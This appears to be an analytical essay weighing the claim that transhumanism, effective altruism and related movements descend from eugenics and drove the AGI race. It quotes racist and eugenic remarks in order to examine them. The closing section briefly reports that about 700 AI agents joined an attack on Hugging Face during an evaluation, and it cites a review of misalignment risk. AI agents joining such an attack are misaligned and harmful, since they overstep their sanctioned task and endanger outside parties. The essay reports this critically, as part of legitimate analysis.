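The Extropians' record is worse, and racist views clearly had a place in their scene. Bostrom wrote that many others on the list would appreciate this kind of bluntness. Another participant ended an email by wishing for "the separation of the white and black races". A year later, the MIT Extropians gave new students a pamphlet in which they claimed that the average woman there was less intelligent and ambitious than the average man, and they said the same of under-represented minorities. Torres acknowledges that some members of the list objected to the two racist emails, and we cannot tell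 from these examples how many members shared such views.

### "Dysgenic" pressures

"Dysgenic" describes a supposed decline in a population's heritable qualities, usually intelligence. First-wave eugenicists used fear of such a decline to justify sterilisation, immigration controls and bans on interracial marriage. In *Existential Risks*, one of the founding papers of longtermism, Bostrom (2002) listed "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might fail to reach its potential. He wrote that advanced civilisation might depend on enough talented people, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. If that continued long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

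Torres quotes the passage only up to this point. In the next paragraph, which begins with "However", Bostrom observed that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, although researchers had not settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. He added that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. He also thought natural evolution was much too slow to have any significant effect before other developments made the issue "moot".

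He also classed the danger as a "crunch", a scenario in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. He thought a crunch much less probable than sudden extinction, and said such scenarios should not have "a dominant role in our thinking at this point".

The full passage plays down the danger, and Torres is wrong to present the danger as one of Bostrom's worries without mentioning this. The passage still partly supports Gebru and Torres's claim. Bostrom treated an old eugenic fear as plausible enough to list, and one of his reasons for not worrying was that genetic engineering would let parents counter it. That is second-wave eugenics in Gebru and Torres's sense. The passage contains nothing about race. Torres guesses at a racial meaning from the phrase "in some places" and the lower fertility of white people at the time.

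A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg provides somewhat better support for the inference. They wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies" and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. According to one of these, earlier researchers had missed the pattern partly because they left out nonwhites. Citing a paper for a correlation does not mean accepting its remarks about race, but the email makes Torres's suspicion understandable.

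Scott Alexander, a blogger widely admired among Rationalists and effective altruists, also wrote that "dysgenics is real" but slow, and probably not "apocalyptic". Torres also cites a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky said he was alarmed by falling IQ scores in Norway. But Yudkowsky rejected the eugenicists' explanation, noting that the decline appeared within families and therefore did not come from immigration or "dysgenic reproduction". In 2012, when someone asked him to design a eugenics programme, he sketched one with taxes and cash bonuses based on each child's expected value to society, though Torres grants that this was a fictional exercise. Both writers are comfortable with ideas that most people avoid, and Alexander accepts one of them, but none of these passages is a serious call to stop anyone from having children.

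### PELTIV and the status of intelligence

Carla Zoe Cremer, a prominent critic of effective altruism, wrote in Vox that in 2019 someone leaked her a document from the Centre for Effective Altruism about PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". By her account, people in leadership positions were testing it as a way for staff to score attendees at the movement's conferences, and had included real names as test cases.

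The criteria included integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness, agreement with the movement's values, and IQ. Candidates could earn points for IQ only if it was above 120, and would lose points for an IQ of 100, the average. People working on global poverty or climate change got low values, while people working on AI or for effective altruist organisations got the highest. One table converted 13 PELTIV points into "3 million aligned dollars".

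Cremer says that the document was clearly a draft, and that the person behind the scheme told her the Centre had dropped it. She asked for a public apology. He agreed that the community should hear about the experiment, but according to Cremer it never did. Some effective altruists have defended the idea by pointing out that charities commonly keep databases on supporters. Others answered that those databases probably do not contain IQ estimates, and worried that guesses about intelligence could let racial bias into decisions.

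That worry is sensible, but nothing in Cremer's description mentions race, heredity or who should have children. Employers and universities also rank people by ability, often unfairly, without being eugenicists. PELTIV matters because it came from inside the movement's central organisation, which makes it better evidence about the institution than a private email from one philosopher. It suggests that some leaders valued IQ highly enough to score people on it, and that the Centre did not adopt the result.

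Other evidence also suggests that intelligence has unusual prestige in effective altruism. Cremer has written that it "plays a dominant role" there, that members introduce one another as intelligent, and that surveys sometimes ask for their IQ. *Against the smarts fetish*, an essay on the movement's forum, makes a similar complaint, though it accepts that IQ tests predict many outcomes. It compares the focus on intelligence to caring so much about vitamin C that one neglects other vitamins. The community therefore does seem preoccupied with IQ. Gebru and Torres trace this preoccupation to the first-wave eugenicists, but a movement that recruits from elite universities and sets its members hard analytical problems could easily have developed it without the eugenicists' influence.

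### Citations of Charles Murray

Torres describes Charles Murray, who wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994) with Richard Herrnstein, as world-renowned for scientific racism. Torres finds Murray's "fingerprints" all over the longtermist community, but the examples vary greatly in strength.

The most direct example is a leaked email in which Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ for genetic reasons in traits like intelligence, was "probably partially correct". He asked the recipient never to tell anyone. The email is evidence of a belief held by someone with a large following in the movements. His wish for secrecy suggests that he expected serious trouble if the email got out, though he may have feared the public's reaction more than that of his own readers.

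In a book chapter, Sandberg and Savulescu used data from *The Bell Curve* to link IQ to poverty, crime, dropping out of school and reliance on welfare. These are claims about individuals, and a person can accept them while rejecting everything Murray says about race. The choice of source shows at least that Sandberg and Savulescu did not consider Murray too disreputable to cite.

Much of the remaining case relies on links to the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, who defended Murray and has said that it would be a "miracle" if every population had the same average IQ. MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all appeared on Harris's podcast after he had promoted Murray, and Harris praised MacAskill's book on its cover. Torres says that a question about the endorsement was deleted from MacAskill's online question-and-answer session. MacAskill may deserve criticism for accepting the endorsement,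 but anyone who infers his views on race from it is relying on his connection to Harris and Harris's connection to Murray.

A smaller example reveals more about ordinary members. The post on genetic enhancement cited Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who are notorious for ranking nations by average IQ. The commenter thought that mentioning them was "probably unwise" and that the author could argue equally well without such controversial figures. The commenter did not object to the data, though one might have expected them to.

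Eugenic ideas also circulate outside these movements. Sear (2021), in *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*, argues that eugenic ideology never entirely left universities and is re-emerging in mainstream academic discussion. If she is right, Gebru and Torres have good reason to be alarmed by the resurgence, but some of what they find among longtermists may reflect a trend in academia, to which many longtermists belong, rather than an inheritance specific to the TESCREAL bundle.

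### The charge of guilt by association

James Hughes, who directs the transhumanist IEET, and the neuroscience researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They say that people who use it imagine Silicon Valley elites and a worldwide network of companies, universities and charities united behind a toxic set of ideologies, and then "connect the dots" from those ideologies to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. They argue that such "conspiracy analysis" always misleads. They share some of the criticisms of the ideologies and the elites, but say the critics ignore the progressive wing that each philosophy also has. Hughes and Sennesh made their case again in July 2025 on the left-wing podcast Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times*.

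*Against TESCREALISM* makes the logical objection that a critic can discredit almost anything by grouping it with bad things. For example, a critic could attack a harmless atheist by first citing the death tolls of godless regimes.

Guilt by association, judging people by the views of others connected with them, is a better objection to the thesis than calling it a conspiracy theory or its grouping arbitrary. The objection applies directly to the argument from Harris to MacAskill, but not to Alexander's email or Singer's book, where the evidence is what the person himself wrote. The thesis is not a conspiracy theory, since a conspiracy requires people to plan together in secret, and Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published writings, reported funding and open affiliations. The grouping is not arbitrary, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky each belong to several of the movements.

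Defenders of the acronym also reply that the movements' central texts contain support for genetic enhancement. They often cite *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on how machines might come to surpass human minds, but it is a weaker example than they suppose, because Bostrom was asking what could happen rather than what people should do. The relevant part is one section, on biological cognition, in a chapter that also covers AI, brain emulation, brain–computer interfaces and better organisations as possible routes to superintelligence. A single paragraph deals with selective breeding. Bostrom wrote there that a classical eugenics programme would face "major political and moral hurdles", and that biotechnology would make it pointless before it produced results. His apology is better evidence, because he says outright in it that he favours parental choice over some enhancements.

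The reply therefore holds for the aims of leading transhumanists, who endorse what philosophers call liberal eugenics in their own words. It does little to show that racism or contempt for disabled people is "pervasive" in all seven movements. Torres is more careful in Truthdig than the paper is, writing that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds these views, but that some of the most influential have "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" them. The quotations support that claim, although "tolerated" is broad enough to include not complaining about a podcast.

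Quotations cannot establish the stronger claim, that the movements are a second wave of eugenics, without a survey of ordinary members and of similar people outside the movements. For effective altruism, a breakdown of spending would also help. A movement that spent heavily on embryo selection would deserve the label much more than one that spent mainly on malaria, regardless of what its best-known philosophers had written on a mailing list.

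## Whether these ideas drive the attempt to build AGI

Torres says the TESCREAL movements have had enormous influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015. The claim that they drive the race to build AGI could mean that they influenced the people who founded and funded the laboratories, that eugenic ideas in particular motivated those people, or that the race would not have started without the movements. There is good evidence that the movements had influence, but little that eugenic ideas motivated these people. Whatever started the race, it no longer depends on these movements, because companies and governments now have so many other reasons to build AGI.

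### Goertzel and the term "AGI"

Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, helped turn AGI into a field of research. He has organised the field since the 2000s through books, workshops and conferences, according to Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. In the same interview, he recalls the early enthusiasts among the Extropians. In 2007 he and Cassio Pennachin published the first book on AGI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had suggested the term AGI, though another researcher, Peter Voss, says he helped coin it.

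According to Globaia, Goertzel aimed for "transhuman AGI". He wrote in his manifesto, quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), that AGI would offer an "indefinite mind lifespan" to people who uploaded their minds to computers, and that humans would "roam the universe". At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that reading Goertzel had convinced her the link between eugenics and AGI was direct, because he wanted AGI to create posthumans. But she said he "wasn't super influential" in her own part of AI research.

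People who adopted Goertzel's term did not necessarily share his aim. He and Pennachin defined AGI as a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A company could build a system that meets OpenAI's definition without wanting a successor to humanity.

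Contributors to the 2007 book also wrote that general intelligence had become an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversies that Murray and Herrnstein's *The Bell Curve* had stoked. They clearly knew about the subject's association with race and IQ, but they mentioned it as an obstacle to their work, which is different from agreeing with Murray.

### Founders and funders

The laboratories' early money is better evidence of influence than the origin of the term. The table follows Globaia.

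| Laboratory | Connection with the movements | Early money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Legg was a co-founder. Another, Demis Hassabis, secured Peter Thiel's investment after that year's Singularity Summit. | Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn invested. |
| OpenAI (2015) | Musk and Thiel were among the first backers. | Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, granted $30 million in 2017. |
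| Anthropic (2021) | Former OpenAI vice-presidents founded it. | It raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. |

Thiel was already involved in the singularitarian movement when Hassabis approached him. He had given Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million, and Discover magazine lists him as speaking on economics and the Singularity at an earlier summit. Bankman-Fried, since convicted of fraud, was the best-known effective altruist to get rich in order to give his money away, and his companies supplied 71 per cent of Anthropic's first-year funding. The movements therefore did influence the laboratories, through these people and their money.

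Some of the other links are weaker. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. The grant therefore funded a safety organisation, which is different from funding the construction of AGI.

Gebru also conceded at the Truthdig event that the researchers behind deep learning, which today's AI systems rely on, were not necessarily in the TESCREAL bundle, naming Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. She said their field later merged with companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. On her account, people from the movements provided a goal and early funding, but the method that worked came from researchers outside them.

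### Was the motive eugenic?

Gebru's own history of the AGI companies suggests that their founders were motivated by fear, rivalry and control rather than a wish to improve human heredity. She said that Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls a leading AGI company, as he did after Google bought DeepMind, and then starts his own. She also said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because it "wasn't effective altruists enough" for them.

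Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres describing a "quest to create a superior being akin to a machine-god", which they trace to earlier eugenic ideals. Goertzel's writings fit this description. To extend it to Hassabis, Altman or Anthropic's founders, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that these people also wanted to replace or improve the human stock, which a list of investors does not provide.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyzed 14 texts by AI executives and found that ten combined belief in a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Both that study and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) use Altman's essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" as an example. Altman begins with people learning to "melt sand" to make computer chips, which makes AI seem like the natural result of thousands of years of discovery rather than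 something people chose to build. Such writing supports Gebru and Torres's point about eschatology, but a promise of universal plenty is not a eugenic aim, and it also serves as effective advertising for AI companies.

The idea of intelligence is a more promising link. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of "universal intelligence" for machines. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite such proposals as an example of presenting a value judgement as a purely technical matter, and see the same problem in debates about human intelligence tests. First-wave eugenicists also treated intelligence as something they could rank and should increase. This resemblance doesn't establish where Legg got the idea or whether it was his reason for founding a company.

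### The Dartmouth proposal, profit and rivalry

The ambition to build a machine with human abilities is older than any of the modern TESCREAL movements. In 1955, 33 years before *Extropy* began, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. They aimed for machines "performing the most advanced human thought activities". Gebru said that AI has had eugenicist undertones since McCarthy's time. If she is right, the TESCREAL movements are not needed to explain those undertones.

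The movements probably contributed by keeping this ambition alive while it was unfashionable. After grand promises in AI led to disappointment and funding cuts, researchers avoided making them for decades. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, interest in AGI revived in the 2010s, when companies like OpenAI took up the term, which later became "central to their marketing efforts".

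Profit explains much of what followed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition does not seem to reflect the ideas of Huxley, or even those of Goertzel.

Spending on AI is also now far larger than the sums these movements contributed. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of combined capital spending that year, or roughly $2 billion a day. The sums Globaia lists for the Singularity Institute, OpenAI's founding and Anthropic's first year, together with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, come to about $1.7 billion, less than one day of that spending. Not all of the companies'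 spending goes on AI, and early money matters more than its size suggests, because a laboratory has to open before it can attract an investor like Microsoft. Still, these companies could easily continue without any money from effective altruists.

The US and Chinese governments are also competing over AI, and neither needs longtermism as a reason to want better AI than the other. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

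Without the movements, DeepMind and OpenAI might have started later or with a more modest goal, which could have delayed the race by years. But once deep learning worked and chatbots sold, several rich companies would very likely have tried to build more general systems anyway. The claim that the race would never have happened without the movements is therefore much weaker than the claim that they helped start it.

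### Brennan's and Habryka's objections to the label

Brennan, writing in Asterisk in 2024, grants that the acronym has some use. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. But both hope that people will settle the galaxy, as Torres also points out, and both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will strongly shape the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and equal laws.

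Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the disagreement over priorities is mainly factual, since anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction within 30 years, whether or not they are a longtermist, will worry more about AI than about climate change.

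If Brennan is right, a forecast could have motivated some founders and funders without longtermist philosophy. But the movements also spread the forecast. At the Truthdig event, Torres recalled that longtermists had struggled years earlier to persuade people like Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously.

Brennan does not respond to the claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics. The essay contains nothing about Huxley or the Eugenics Society, and much of it concerns Torres's opposition to economic growth. A reader could accept all of Brennan's criticisms and still think the claim is true.

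Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objects to being grouped with cosmists, joking that he is apparently great friends with them despite never having met one. He has a point about present-day Rationalists, but the connection did exist among the leadership. Goertzel was once a director of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020).

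Other LessWrong readers doubt that the label fits the industry. In the comments on *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres's later defence of the label, one reader guessed that fewer than 20 per cent of tech company employees are transhumanists. But Gebru and Torres's claim is about founders and funders, not employees in general.

### The harms attributed to AGI projects

Gebru and Torres blame the AGI race for harms that people already suffer. Their main engineering complaint is that nobody can properly test a system meant for any task. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 for summarising academic papers, solving mathematics problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it had given users authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass and antisemitism.

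They also object to the resources these systems use. Large models need a great deal of energy, and the environmental damage falls most heavily on marginalised groups. The models also need datasets too big for their makers to check. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images for training image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Smaller projects can lose funding. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had withdrawn because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the big models performed poorly in those languages.

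Gebru and Torres argue that describing AI as a thinking being helps companies evade accountability by drawing attention away from the people who build the systems and the people they exploit. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and said the work had left them "mentally scarred". Gebru and Torres argue that talk of "safety" can also help companies evade accountability, because a company that promises to save humanity from AGI can call itself a safety organisation while selling unsafe products.

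Most of these harms don't require a belief in AGI. A company that only wanted to sell an image generator could still use a badly checked dataset, and one that only wanted a cheap content filter could still underpay its data labelers. The problem of scope, however, follows directly from trying to make a system general.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion, that AGI should not be the field's guiding goal, without relying on a eugenic origin. They cite Gebru and Torres on the difficulty of testing, but their own argument is about how researchers choose goals. Their paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference, and one of its 16 authors, Jacob Metcalf, co-edited the First Monday special issue.

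Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared term "AGI" hides disagreement about what people are trying to build, and that vague goals lead to experiments whose results cannot refute anything. Incentives such as profit or a high benchmark score can make a goal popular even when it has little scientific or social merit. Appealing to generality also lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, while affected communities and experts from other disciplines have little say. They recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and having a wider range of people choose them.

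They also consider the reply that researchers could keep the goal and define it better, for instance with levels of AGI like those used for self-driving cars. They admit that this might reduce some of the problems, but they think a single unifying goal would still crowd out other goals, and that the hype attached to the word would persist even with a better definition. Gebru and Torres similarly close by urging researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety ...".

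### Extending the lineage to AI safety

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro extend the claim of eugenic descent to AI safety research. They argue that the field's intellectual roots help explain why it treats anti-Blackness as outside its scope. To measure the omission, they had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the yearly total and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

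Silva and Oduro's definitions usually put research on social bias under ethics, so the zero is less surprising than it looks. They acknowledge this and offer other measures that do not depend on the categories. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. This is a serious gap in safety research, because those papers concern the side effects of its own methods.

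The count does not show why the gap exists. Eugenic ancestry might explain it, but so might the habit of sending research on bias to ethics conferences, or funders' preference for technical work. Silva and Oduro take the claim of eugenic ancestry from Gebru and Torres without testing it. The field's published research is also less focused on apocalyptic risks than its reputation suggests. Silva and Oduro found only 28 safety papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, while interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the total.

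### The argument in 2026

Gebru and Torres wrote in 2024 that earlier attempts to build AGI had been largely unsuccessful. General systems have since become much more capable. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that in October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, all produced by one unreleased model. Critics can no longer dismiss the attempt to build AGI by saying that general systems do not work.

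Mathematics is unusually easy to check, however. About 45 per cent of those manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so people can trust the result without testing the whole system. No comparable check exists for misalignment, the pursuit of goals that a system's makers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR gave its best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This supports Gebru and Torres's worry about systems that nobody can properly test.

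It also weakens their view that warnings of danger are mainly a way to evade accountability. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A company can still talk about extinction to avoid talking about what it pays data workers, but here the state is using the danger of advanced AI to hold a company to account.
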